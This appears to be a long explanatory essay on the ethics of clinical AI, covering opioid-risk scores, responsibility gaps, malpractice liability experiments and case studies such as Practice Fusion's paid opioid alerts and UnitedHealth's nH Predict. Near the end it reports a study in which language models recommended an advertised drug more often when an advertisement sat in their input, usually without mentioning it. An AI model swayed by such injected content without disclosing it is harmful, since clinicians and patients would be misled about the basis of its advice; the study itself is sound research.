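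Pozzi also thinks the software makes the injustice harder to escape. If one prejudiced doctor dismisses a patient, a colleague may notice and overrule him. A score can influence every doctor and pharmacist who looks it up, and doctors who ignore it may risk legal trouble for overprescribing. Pozzi calls the result a "contestability vacuum". As evidence of the scores' influence, she cites a study in which clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying profiles, except for acute conditions they could verify. But clinicians might react the same way to a prescription history without a score, so the study doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect.

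Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, replies that a charge of epistemic injustice needs evidence. Fricker's account requires the listener to be prejudiced, and a doctor who ignores a patient because of automation bias may have no prejudice against her. Hummel also argues that not every loss of credibility is unjust, borrowing the example of airline passengers, who care a great deal about the flight but have no claim to advise the pilot. If a well-validated score predicted addiction better than patients' own accounts, a doctor might be right to believe the score. He adds that the good a tool does could sometimes outweigh even a real epistemic injustice.

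Yet Hummel accepts the charge against NarxCare because the software has poor accuracy. He cites a validation study that compared one of its measures with a standard questionnaire on substance use. The patients the measure wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. The software may therefore have cast doubt on some of the patients who most needed pain relief.

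He acknowledges a limit to his demand for evidence. Established tests don't detect fibromyalgia pain, so if researchers count only test results as evidence, patients will never be able to show that doctors wrongly disbelieved them. He also separates the question of whether a tool does its job from what that job should be. Even a perfectly accurate misuse score couldn't show that a clinic should care more about prescribing fewer opioids than about relieving pain, and patients' experience matters a great deal to that choice.

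Whether a doctor should change her mind depends partly on what the patient says. Suppose a sound score gives a patient a 20% chance of misusing opioids, and she denies it. If every patient who doesn't misuse opioids denies it, and so do nine in ten of those who do, her denial lowers the probability only to about 18%, so a doctor who gives it little weight isn't necessarily prejudiced. But suppose the patient explains that the four prescribers on her record all work at one pain clinic, and a phone call confirms it. If such an explanation is five times as common among patients who don't misuse opioids, the probability falls to about 5%. A doctor who doesn't make the call has ignored good evidence, whether from prejudice, haste or too much faith in the score, though the reason would have made little difference to Kathryn.

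### When refusal is an empty option

*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* holds that a right to refuse is meaningful only when the patient has a clinically reasonable alternative. Many patients have no such alternative, and some can't make the choice.

Some patients have lost the capacity to decide because of dementia, delirium or sedation, so someone else has to decide for them, ideally according to what they would have wanted. A daughter who speaks for her unconscious father needs the same facts about reliability and alternatives that he would have needed. She also has to decide by his values, and may have to guess whether he would have chosen like the teacher or the violinist. It's much better to ask him while he can still answer. *Ethical considerations in implementing AI for mortality prediction in the emergency department* (Petersson, Vincent and colleagues, 2023)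 describes a Swedish tool that predicts whether patients will die unexpectedly within 30 days of an emergency visit. The staff interviewed for the study hadn't yet used it. A tool like this could prompt a doctor to ask a patient about her wishes in time, or it could lead the staff to assume they already know them.

In an emergency there may be no time to explain a prediction or arrange a second opinion. Ploug and Holm note that patients can currently seek a second opinion only for non-urgent treatment, although time pressure makes automation bias more likely. They say that emergencies will need a different approach. A hospital could, for instance, have a second, independent system check every high-stakes result automatically, but it would first have to make sure that the extra alarms didn't delay treatment. Once the patient is stable, she can still challenge the prediction if it continues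 to affect her care.

If the only clinic in town won't treat patients without the software, even a conscious and well-informed patient must forgo care to refuse it. The sickest patients, who have the most at stake, may be the least likely to refuse. Parchmann's participants expected sicker patients to be more receptive to treatment suggestions, and one wondered whom to trust if the AI predicted a good outcome while the physician hesitated.

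Even without a separate pathway, a clinic in this position can rerun the program after the patient corrects the facts in her record, and it can have a doctor examine her without looking at the score. Neither requires much of the clinic. If it offers nothing of the kind, it can't treat her agreement as a sign that she trusts the tool, because she would have had to agree whether or not she trusted it.

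## Who is responsible when a clinician follows a prediction?

If a prediction harms a patient who could neither check nor refuse it, the patient or her family will want somebody to answer for the harm. The clinician who followed the prediction is the obvious candidate, because she made the decision and her name is on the record. According to Omeljančiuk and colleagues, most clinicians and patients think clinicians should remain accountable for AI's errors. Whether the clinician deserves the blame depends on what she could have done and what she should have known.

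### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone. The control condition is that the harm traces back to something she did freely. The epistemic condition is that she understood what she was doing, what might follow and why it mattered morally, or was at fault for not understanding.

A clinician who follows an opaque output usually has some control, since she can decline to follow it. But a hospital can make declining harder. Omeljančiuk and colleagues warn about workflows that go straight to the next scan when a doctor accepts a finding but require a written justification when she disagrees. A doctor with 40 scans left can still disagree, so she keeps some responsibility, but the hospital shares it because it chose to make disagreement slow.

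The knowledge condition is harder to apply. Mishra's *Black-box AI in Medicine* discusses a model that diagnoses childhood diseases from medical records and was more accurate than junior doctors but less accurate than senior ones. To use it well, a doctor needs to know how accurate it is for this kind of case, whether its explanation should change her confidence in it, how her own accuracy compares, and how much weight to give its diagnosis. Whatever she decides will assume some answer to these questions. A junior doctor who overrules the model on a hunch assumes that she is at least as accurate as it is, which is probably false.

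Ignorance excuses a clinician only if she isn't to blame for it. Mishra contrasts a doctor who can't treat a disease because nobody has discovered how with one who wasn't paying attention when medical school covered it. Likewise, a doctor who skips the training session on a tool's limits and then uses a model meant for children on an adult is to blame for not knowing those limits. If the hospital never told anyone about them, it bears most of the blame.

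Some philosophers would blame an ignorant person only if she knowingly did wrong at some earlier point, which would excuse almost everyone. Mishra finds it more practical to ask what a doctor could reasonably have foreseen, and adds that the doctor deserves less blame when the missing knowledge lies far outside her training. Knowing how to assess a model's accuracy often does. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues, 2025), a review of 58 articles, found that concrete guidance on what physicians need to be able to do with AI remains ambiguous.

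Mishra expects somebody to make these answers available to doctors so that they don't have to work them out themselves. A hospital that buys a tool without providing them leaves its doctors with the ignorance they will later give as an excuse.

Even when a doctor is well informed, it can be unclear whether she is to blame for a mistake. Suppose she is exactly as reliable as the model, disagrees with it, keeps to her own diagnosis without much thought and turns out to be wrong. Some philosophers defend keeping to one's own view against an equal, partly because it seems intuitively right, and she acted on the same intuition. Mishra compares her to a passer-by who slaps a choking stranger on the back and makes things worse. Some doctors might have done the same, but he isn't excused, because he had none of their reasons. Mishra leaves open whether the doctor's intuition excuses her. A hospital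 can make the question less pressing by testing different ways of handling disagreements and telling its doctors which one works best. A doctor who then ignored that advice could hardly use intuition as an excuse.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. When such a machine harms someone, there may be nobody who could have predicted or controlled its behaviour well enough to deserve the blame. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, point out that a doctor may also become less able to justify her decisions to patients or to live up to her own professional standards.

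The usual reply is that people still make the choices around an opaque model. Somebody selects the training data, buys the tool, sets the threshold, decides what treatment follows, and checks or fails to check the results. Suppose Adam Hart, the nurse in Henderson, had said nothing and the fluids had filled the patient's lungs. Even if nobody could have explained the model's calculation, the harm would have come from the protocol, and whoever approved it should have foreseen that some flagged patients would be on dialysis.

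Matthias's argument also applies less well to "locked" models, which don't change after deployment. Their mistakes follow a fairly stable, measurable pattern, so a hospital that doesn't measure them can't claim they were unpredictable.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept that medicine has always spread responsibility over teams. They think AI is different because a colleague can explain their part in a decision, while nobody may be able to reconstruct the model's. This is true of a single prediction. A hospital may be unable to explain why the model gave a patient a 2% risk of sepsis, but it can say how many patients with that score develop sepsis and when it last checked. That should satisfy a family who want to know whether anyone was careless, but it won't satisfy a family who want to know why the model missed their mother's sepsis.

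Some harms will remain for which nobody is to blame. Mishra distinguishes two kinds of responsibility gap. In a weak gap, everyone follows the accepted standards but the standards are out of date, which is a reason to update them and perhaps to blame whoever should have done so sooner. In a strong gap, a patient comes to harm even though everyone follows the best standards possible, and this is ordinary medical bad luck.

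A better tool can widen the strong gap while making patients safer. Suppose doctors working alone injure 100 patients a year, 60 of them through carelessness. With a model, they injure 70, including 20 through carelessness. Injuries fall by 30, but the number for which nobody is to blame rises from 40 to 50. Mishra thinks it would be backwards to give up better results for patients to have someone to blame. This seems right as long as the injured patients are looked after. In New Zealand and Sweden, patients can get compensation without proving that a doctor was at fault.

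### Meaningful human control

A hospital can also try to prevent responsibility gaps. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for "meaningful human control". As Pozzi and Santoni de Sio restate them, the tracking condition requires the whole system, including its staff, rules and software, to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The tracing condition requires at least one person in the system to understand what the technology can really do and to recognise her own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

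One way to test for tracking is to change a morally relevant fact and see whether the treatment changes. In Henderson, the protocol did not account for the patient's dialysis catheter, and her treatment changed only because Hart objected and a physician decided to change it. Software that recommends the same finger-numbing drug to the teacher and the violinist also fails the test, unless a doctor asks about their lives before prescribing it. Putting a person at the end of the process is therefore not enough if that person never learns the patient's reasons or can't act on them.

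Omeljančiuk and colleagues (2026) start from the work of Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma, who held that medicine has an internal morality because its purpose is the good of the sick person. For Pellegrino, a clinician must answer three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI can help with the first two, but the third takes practical wisdom and falls to someone who has publicly committed to using her knowledge for the patient's good. A clinician therefore has a duty to use a tool that has proved more accurate, but no duty to let its output replace her judgement.

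From this they derive five requirements for meaningful human control:

- Clinicians can override the output.
- Rejecting an output is as easy as accepting it.
- Clinicians understand the tool well enough to see where it doesn't fit a patient.
- Patients know that AI is involved.
- Clinicians choose which of the available tools to use.

The requirement about rejecting outputs is the most useful, because it can be broken even when every screen has an override button. The paper is less convincing on conflicts between the requirements and other goals. Omeljančiuk and colleagues say that any institutional or technical demand that undermines the clinician's moral agency must give way. But a reviewer can add more errors to an accurate tool's output than she removes, and AI-supported screening in the Swedish MASAI trial found more breast cancers with 44% fewer human readings. If patients do better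 with less human judgement, insisting on more of it puts the clinician's role ahead of the patient's good, which Pellegrino is unlikely to have wanted. The argument works better for decisions about treatment. A woman whose mammogram shows a tumour still needs to discuss her treatment with someone, even if fewer radiologists read the image.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that control also requires epistemic justice, which means giving people the credit they deserve as sources of knowledge. A system can't respond to a patient's reasons if nobody listens to the patient. Their example is NarxCare, the software that scores patients for opioid misuse. A hospital discharged one patient, Kathryn, while she was still unwell. Her record included her pet's medication, which had counted towards her score. She could have explained this if anyone had given her the chance.

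The paper describes three ways in which patients' reasons get lost. Staff may treat a patient as a source of data rather than as someone with something to say. A patient whom doctors have repeatedly disbelieved may lose confidence in her ability to explain herself. Or she may be able to explain but keep quiet because she expects nobody to take her explanation seriously. Some evidence supports the first, since studies report that clinicians sometimes cut conversations short after seeing a worrying score. The other two are plausible, but the paper infers them from general accounts of injustice and doesn't show how often they happen.

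The tracking condition also leaves open whose reasons should prevail. A patient in pain wants relief, while her doctor may reasonably fear an overdose. A system can consider both views fairly and still have to disappoint the patient or the doctor. Epistemic justice entitles the patient to be heard, but it doesn't settle what the doctor should prescribe.

### When the clinician is there to take the blame

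The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the wrong person may also be held responsible. She calls an operator a "moral crumple zone" when the operator takes the blame for a failure of an automated system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while the blamed operator protects the system and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both concentrated on the operators' mistakes and paid less attention to the confusing machinery they were working with.

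Tom Lawton and colleagues made a similar argument about medicine in 2024, warning that clinicians could become "liability sinks" who absorb the legal consequences of an AI's recommendation although they had no part in reaching it and can't easily check it. Omeljančiuk and colleagues borrow the term "responsibility choreography" for the same situation, in which clinicians remain fully accountable but have lost the power to decide. These are mostly arguments about what could happen, and they don't establish how often hospitals have blamed clinicians for a machine's mistakes.

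A hospital could easily create such a job. At the earlier rate of ten seconds per case, a radiologist has to approve 360 outputs an hour. If a proper check takes two minutes, properly checking one hour's outputs would take her 12 hours. She will miss errors, and when one of them harms a patient, she will be on record as having approved it.

Who is wronged by this depends on what the hospital tells patients about the review and on who is blamed when the review misses something.

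| | Patients know how brief the review is | Patients think a doctor checks every result properly |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital takes the blame for missed errors | Neither, if the tool is good enough without a proper review | The patient |
| The reviewer takes the blame | The clinician | Both |

The patient can object that the hospital misled her about how she was protected, even if her own result was correct, while the clinician can object to being blamed for something she had no fair chance to prevent. If the tool isn't safe with such a brief review, the hospital wrongs patients in every case, whatever it tells them.

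Elish, Lawton and their colleagues don't rely on a theory of exploitation, but the four-question test applies to the radiologist as well as to patients. The hospital gains because it saves on staff and has someone to blame. If she needs the job and can't change the workload, that gain depends on her weak position. She gets less than the hospital owes her, because an employer that makes someone answerable for errors owes that person a real chance to catch them. The hospital probably wouldn't want to explain the arrangement to her in a job interview. If all this is true, the hospital is exploiting her.

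She is still partly to blame. If she signs "reviewed" 360 times an hour, she knows the word is misleading. The threat of losing her job reduces her blame, but she could at least report the problem. A senior radiologist who can safely refuse has much less excuse.

### What mock jurors think

Whether clinicians absorb the blame depends partly on how other people judge them. Researchers have tested this by describing an imaginary malpractice case to members of the public and asking whether the doctor is liable.

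In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI advised a doctor on treatment and the patient came to harm. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly if she had accepted it. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting it did not soften their judgment in the same way.

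Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 participants. Participants judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality more harshly if an AI had found it. Bernstein says that missing something the AI found could be worse for the radiologist than missing it without any AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* adds that participants were less likely to find a radiologist liable when she had agreed with the AI than when she had disagreed, and that telling them the AI's error rate also reduced perceived liability.

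The effect of the error rate makes sense. The tool described earlier flags 585 of 10,000 patients, of whom only 90 have the disease, so a radiologist who dismisses one of its flags will be right about 85% of the time. But a malpractice case arises only from the other 15%, and jurors who hear that "the AI found it" may not realise how often the AI flags patients who don't have the disease.

Bernstein's team published a follow-up in *Nature Health* in 2026. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, the researchers divided nearly 300 mock jurors into two groups and told them about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. The first group heard that he had read the scan once, with the AI's result, and the second heard that he had read it twice, before and after seeing the result. Nearly 75% of the first group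 thought he had failed in his duty of care, compared with 53% of the second. If the groups were about equal in size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the jurors seem to have rewarded him for looking diligent. It is less clear that the extra reading helps patients, because experiments in which doctors gave their own answer first haven't shown that this reliably protects them from an AI's errors. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the study, told Radiology Business that such findings can help hospitals decide which workflow to adopt and whether to settle a case. But a hospital that follows them may pay for a second reading because of how it looks in court.

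AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care, notes that the follow-up can't predict the outcome of real cases, and that nobody knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI missed the bleed too. Unlike real jurors, people who read a short summary don't hear lawyers or expert witnesses, or argue with other jurors. Many countries don't use juries for these cases, and *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) points out that the US findings may not carry over to legal systems in which court-appointed experts determine liability.

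### How fear of blame changes decisions

Doctors who expect jurors to think this way have a reason to follow an AI that they believe is wrong. Suppose that a doctor who harms a patient has a 50% chance of being found liable if she followed the AI and a 75% chance if she rejected its advice. If either she or the AI is right, and the AI is wrong with probability q, her risk of liability is 0.50 × q if she follows it and 0.75 × (1 − q) if she doesn't. Following the AI is therefore safer for her whenever q is below 60%. But if both kinds of mistake would be equally harmful, the patient would want her to reject the advice once q passed 50%. When q is between 50% and 60%, the doctor reduces her own risk by following advice that is probably worse for the patient.

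NarxCare puts even stronger pressure of this kind on doctors. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio report that those who prescribe opioids despite a high score may lose their licences. Liability is supposed to make professionals take responsibility for their decisions, but here a doctor is safest if she follows the score, and she bears little risk when a patient goes home in pain. In a study that Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite, 20% of the patients such software had flagged for apparently shopping around for drugs had cancer.

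Fear of malpractice claims can also push doctors away from AI. Tacconelli and colleagues note that people generally expect this fear to discourage physicians from following AI advice, especially when it departs from standard care. The radiology experiments suggest that a radiologist may also prefer not to have the AI at all if missing a bleed that it found is worse for her than missing the bleed without AI. The same fear could lead her to resist buying a good tool and then to follow it too readily once the hospital has bought it.

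Assigning blame more fairly would reduce both pressures. A reviewer of a bad outcome should ask what the doctor knew at the time, including how often the tool's flags are false, and not only whether the tool was right. A doctor who recorded a good reason for departing from the advice should be no worse off than one who followed it, and following the advice should not protect a doctor who had clear evidence against it.

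### What each party must be able to answer for

If responsibility follows control and knowledge, each party should answer for the choices that it makes and for what it could reasonably have found out:

| | What it controls | What it must be able to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | The examination, the conversation with the patient and the decision in her case | Why did this output fit this patient, and what did you do with evidence against it? |
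| Hospital | The purchase, threshold, protocol, training, staffing and monitoring | How well does the tool work here, and could your staff realistically reject its output? |
| Developer | The training data, design, testing and stated limits | Whom did you test it on, where does it fail, and whom did you tell? |
| Regulator | The evidence required before and after a tool goes on sale, and the penalties for misuse | Why did you allow this use, and do your rules punish doctors for good judgement? |

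One party's failure doesn't excuse another's, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided among them. In Kathryn's case, the doctor should have asked her about the drugs in her record. The hospital would have to explain why a score could influence a discharge so heavily, and the developer would have to explain why a pet's prescriptions could raise a person's score. The authorities that made it dangerous for doctors to ignore the score would have to explain what they expected a doctor to do when the score was wrong.

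## Which real cases amount to exploitation?

Of six documented cases in which people relied on software for care, only one clearly meets the four-question test for exploitation. In that case, a medical-records company took money from an opioid maker to influence what doctors prescribed. A lawsuit over an insurer's use of predictions is still undecided. Of the other four, one involves weak evidence, one involves poor consent, one involves a conflict of interest with no proven effect on care, and one involves a tool that seems simply to have helped patients.

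The test consists of four questions: who gains from the deference, whether the gain depends on the patient being unable to check the output or go elsewhere, whether she gets less than she is owed, and whether the arrangement would continue if she knew all about it. Courts don't use this test, so a company's conduct can count as exploitation without breaking any law.

### Practice Fusion's opioid alerts

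Practice Fusion supplied doctors with electronic records software. According to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2020), it made its money from drug advertising instead of from selling and supporting the software. The software displayed clinical decision support alerts, which suggest a course of action while the doctor is treating a patient.

In January 2020, Practice Fusion admitted that it had asked a major opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. It had promoted the deal as a good investment for the opioid maker. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* says that the opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Prosecutors said that the pain alerts departed from the guidelines of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

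The company agreed to pay over $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and about $118.6 million in civil settlements. It admitted only to the opioid deal. The civil settlements also resolved allegations about 13 other sponsored alerts and allegations that the company made false statements to get its software certified. Prosecutors alleged that drug companies helped choose the guidelines behind the alerts, set the criteria for showing them, and sometimes wrote the text.

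Practice Fusion's software produced more than 230 million alerts between 2016 and 2019, according to court documents cited in MedCity News' *Practice Fusion allegedly weaponized EHRs in kickback scheme*. If all of them were the opioid alert, the company sold each one for less than half a cent. The number of patients harmed is much less clear, because doctors wrote many prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts but would have written some of them anyway.

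Even so, this case meets the test. Practice Fusion and the opioid maker both gained, and their gain depended on neither patients nor doctors knowing why the alert appeared. The arrangement could hardly have worked if the alert had said who paid for it. Patients who were owed advice about their pain got advice that a marketing department had helped to write. Those who needed the drug were exploited too, as were the 15 patients at Southside who turned out to have the disease.

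The opioid maker was paying Practice Fusion to reach the doctors who would follow the alert, so the fact that doctors were free to ignore it is no defense. In an article described by Managed Healthcare Executive, officials from the health department's inspector general's office compare a commercially biased tool to a trusted colleague who is secretly a sales representative. The doctor who followed the alert in good faith made a mistake, but the two companies exploited her patient. The alert was probably closer to a fixed rule than to a statistical prediction, but either way the companies were selling the doctor's habit of relying on her software.

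The agreement with prosecutors required Practice Fusion to publish documents about the scheme and to have an independent organisation approve any future sponsored alert. In November 2020 Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty to federal charges that included conspiring to pay Practice Fusion kickbacks.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Many older Americans need post-acute care, which is nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. If they belong to a Medicare Advantage plan, a private insurer decides whether to pay for it. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care she will need.

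Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in November 2023, which alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of health insurers, describes the case and reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target for staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that those who missed it risked discipline. If that target applied to each patient, a 20-day prediction would have left staff less than five hours of leeway.

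UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. NaviHealth told Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT who first investigated it, that the tool only helps to inform families and caregivers about the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that a spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, gave the same account and said the lawsuit has no merit.

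The best-known figure in the case, a 90% error rate, is misleading. The complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials were reversed on appeal but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. We can infer very little from these appeals about the other 9,980 denials, since patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. The low appeal rate matters more than the error rate for judging exploitation, because an insurer that has to reverse 18 denials and saves money on 9,980 has little financial reason to get the first decision right.

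The health department's inspector general published better numbers in June 2026. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. NaviHealth handled half of these requests and denied 14% of those, while insurers denied 11% of the requests they decided themselves and other contractors denied 9%. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of all denials, and insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed. The reversal rate was 99.7% for UnitedHealth's own plans, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

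If naviHealth receives 1,000 such requests, it denies 140. At the average rate, patients appeal about 25 of those denials and win about 24. Nobody reviews the other 115. The inspector general concluded that some patients were initially wrongly denied necessary care, and was concerned about those who never appealed.

These figures count against naviHealth, but they don't show what nH Predict did. They concern whether patients could enter a facility, while the dispute in Lokken is about when payment stopped. The inspector general also found that naviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation facilities. UnitedHealth gave the court a sworn statement that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for either, and the plaintiffs produced nothing to contradict it. So naviHealth's highest denial rates are for facilities where it apparently doesn't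 use the tool.

The same caution applies to an October 2024 Senate investigation. According to a document in the records of the North Dakota Legislative Assembly (2025), the investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% to 22.7% between 2019 and 2022, as the company introduced nH Predict. The timing is suspicious, but a company that buys a business to control the cost of post-acute care may deny more of it with or without a model.

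The court has yet to decide the main question. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, under which clinical staff and physicians were to make these decisions. The *Order* (2026) that the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota issued in March requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed the tool to replace physicians, how much it expected to save by buying naviHealth, how it rewarded staff, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. The court refused to make the company reveal the tool's source code and data.

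In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence on whether the case can proceed as a class action to September 14. In August the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. In their *Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs say they want compensation for overpaid premiums and that UnitedHealth raised this defence too late. At the end of September, HEALTH CARE un-covered still described class certification as a possibility. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026) wrote to UnitedHealth's insurance arm in July, citing the inspector general's reports.

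The case is therefore unresolved. If the plaintiffs are right, it meets the test for exploitation. UnitedHealth saved money when patients left care early, and the savings depended on sick, elderly people not appealing. Its obligation to them is unusually clear because it had promised in writing that clinicians would decide. If clinicians did decide, and denied many requests, UnitedHealth may still have treated patients badly, but not by deferring to a prediction.

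Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar class action. Cigna faces one over a different system, PxDx, which the plaintiffs allege let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. Cigna has said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures. The courts haven't settled these claims either. But if the alleged speed is accurate, Cigna's doctors spent about a second on each claim, compared with ten seconds per case for the radiologist in the earlier example, which is too little time to count as human oversight.

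### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, the largest supplier of hospital record systems in the United States, includes a sepsis model in its software. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it properly. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at their own institution:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
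|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Wong and colleagues also found a 63% chance that it would give a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to one without, compared with 50% for random guessing. Epic had reported figures between 76% and 83%.

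Epic replied that the researchers hadn't tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. This is a fair objection to the table, because a different threshold would have changed how many cases the model missed. But it doesn't explain the 63%, which measures how well the model ranks patients, regardless of the threshold.

Epic did change the model. STAT reported in 2022 that the company had begun advising hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it, had revised its definition of sepsis, and had made it less dependent on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that relies on her order can look accurate without giving her any new information. In a 2024 study, Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, examined this kind of problem using records from before the overhaul. The model ranked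 patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 53% of the time when they counted just those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood.

Epic had weak evidence for its model, and any hospital that switched it on without testing it was negligent. Epic had a commercial interest in wide adoption, and STAT reported in 2021 that it gave hospitals financial rewards for using its algorithms. Patients couldn't have known how poorly the model performed, but the case lacks evidence that Epic or the hospitals knew, or that they profited from patients not finding out. The Michigan tests also didn't show that anyone died for lack of an alert, because doctors and nurses also find sepsis without one. After 2021, ignorance was a much worse excuse. A hospital that kept using the old version after that without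 testing it, to save money, would be much closer to exploiting its patients.

### Koko's experiment with GPT-3

Koko runs an online service where people in distress receive short messages of support from other users. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that about 4,000 people had received messages written with the help of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. This case only partly resembles the others, because the helpers weren't clinicians and the model made no clinical predictions. But vulnerable people relied on the messages, and Koko was using those people to test its idea.

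Morris wrote that users rated the messages more highly than those written by people alone, and that response times fell by half. He added that the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them. Many readers took this to mean that Koko had experimented on distressed people without telling them and without review by an ethics board. Morris replied that readers had misunderstood him. He said that helpers had chosen to use the feature, and that each message carried a note that a bot had helped with it. Koko had already withdrawn the feature.

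If the notes were there, Koko told people roughly what was going on, though one could fairly object that a short note isn't proper consent to an experiment. If the notes weren't there, Koko failed the disclosure question by its founder's own account. Even then, the case for exploitation would be weak, because the service was free, Koko gained mainly knowledge and publicity, and nobody has shown that the messages hurt anyone. Wood would count those gains, but on the public evidence this was careless research, not exploitation. Morris also announced the results in a series of tweets, which gave readers no way to check them.

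### OpenEvidence and advertising to doctors

OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, is free to doctors because advertisers pay for it. The company told NBC News that about 65% of US doctors used it in almost 27 million clinical encounters in April 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed the 65%. The service received more than 42 million questions in September. At that rate, the $400 million to $500 million it expects from advertising this year is about a dollar a question.

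The advertisers are often drug and device companies. Few patients know about any of this, according to the NBC report quoted in beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*.

The company says that advertisers can't affect its answers. Its advertising policy (OpenEvidence, 2024) describes the answers and the advertisements as coming from "fully unconnected systems" and promises to mark advertisements clearly. It also says that advertising lets the company serve doctors in small practices as well as those in rich hospitals. That wider access is a real benefit. But the policy allows contextual advertising, which is matched to what the reader is looking at, and native advertising, which is designed to resemble the content around it. The company can also change the policy at any time.

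Even if the two systems were perfectly separate, advertisements could still influence the doctor. If she asks which blood thinner suits her patient and sees an advertisement for one drug beside an accurate list of four, the advertiser is paying for the chance that she will choose that one. Nina Singh, a physician, and Michelle Mello warn in a Viewpoint summarised by Populer that advertisements placed beside relevant clinical questions can influence clinicians. They want strict limits on matching advertisements to particular questions, clear labels, and continuing oversight by health systems and professional bodies.

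Most of the doctors NBC interviewed said that they checked the sources OpenEvidence cites only when an answer surprised them, according to the Gizmodo article as reposted by SoylentNews. An answer that favoured one of four reasonable drugs wouldn't surprise them, so they would be unlikely to check its sources.

An experiment published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026 shows how that could happen if an advertisement did reach the model. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the same clinical cases with and without a labelled drug advertisement placed before each case. ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* reports that the models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses with the advertisement and 35% without it. In a subset of written answers, only about 30% mentioned the advertisement.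 The models mostly did not follow the advertisement when the drug was clearly worse or had no evidence behind it. In a news release quoted in HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026), the lead researcher, Mahmud Omar, says the answers often appeared reasonable, which could make the influence easy to miss.

This doesn't show that OpenEvidence's answers are biased, because the researchers put the advertisements into the models' input, which OpenEvidence says it doesn't do. They also didn't study whether any patient got a different prescription. And if two drugs are equally good, a patient who gets the advertised one loses out only if it costs her more, for example an extra $80 a month.

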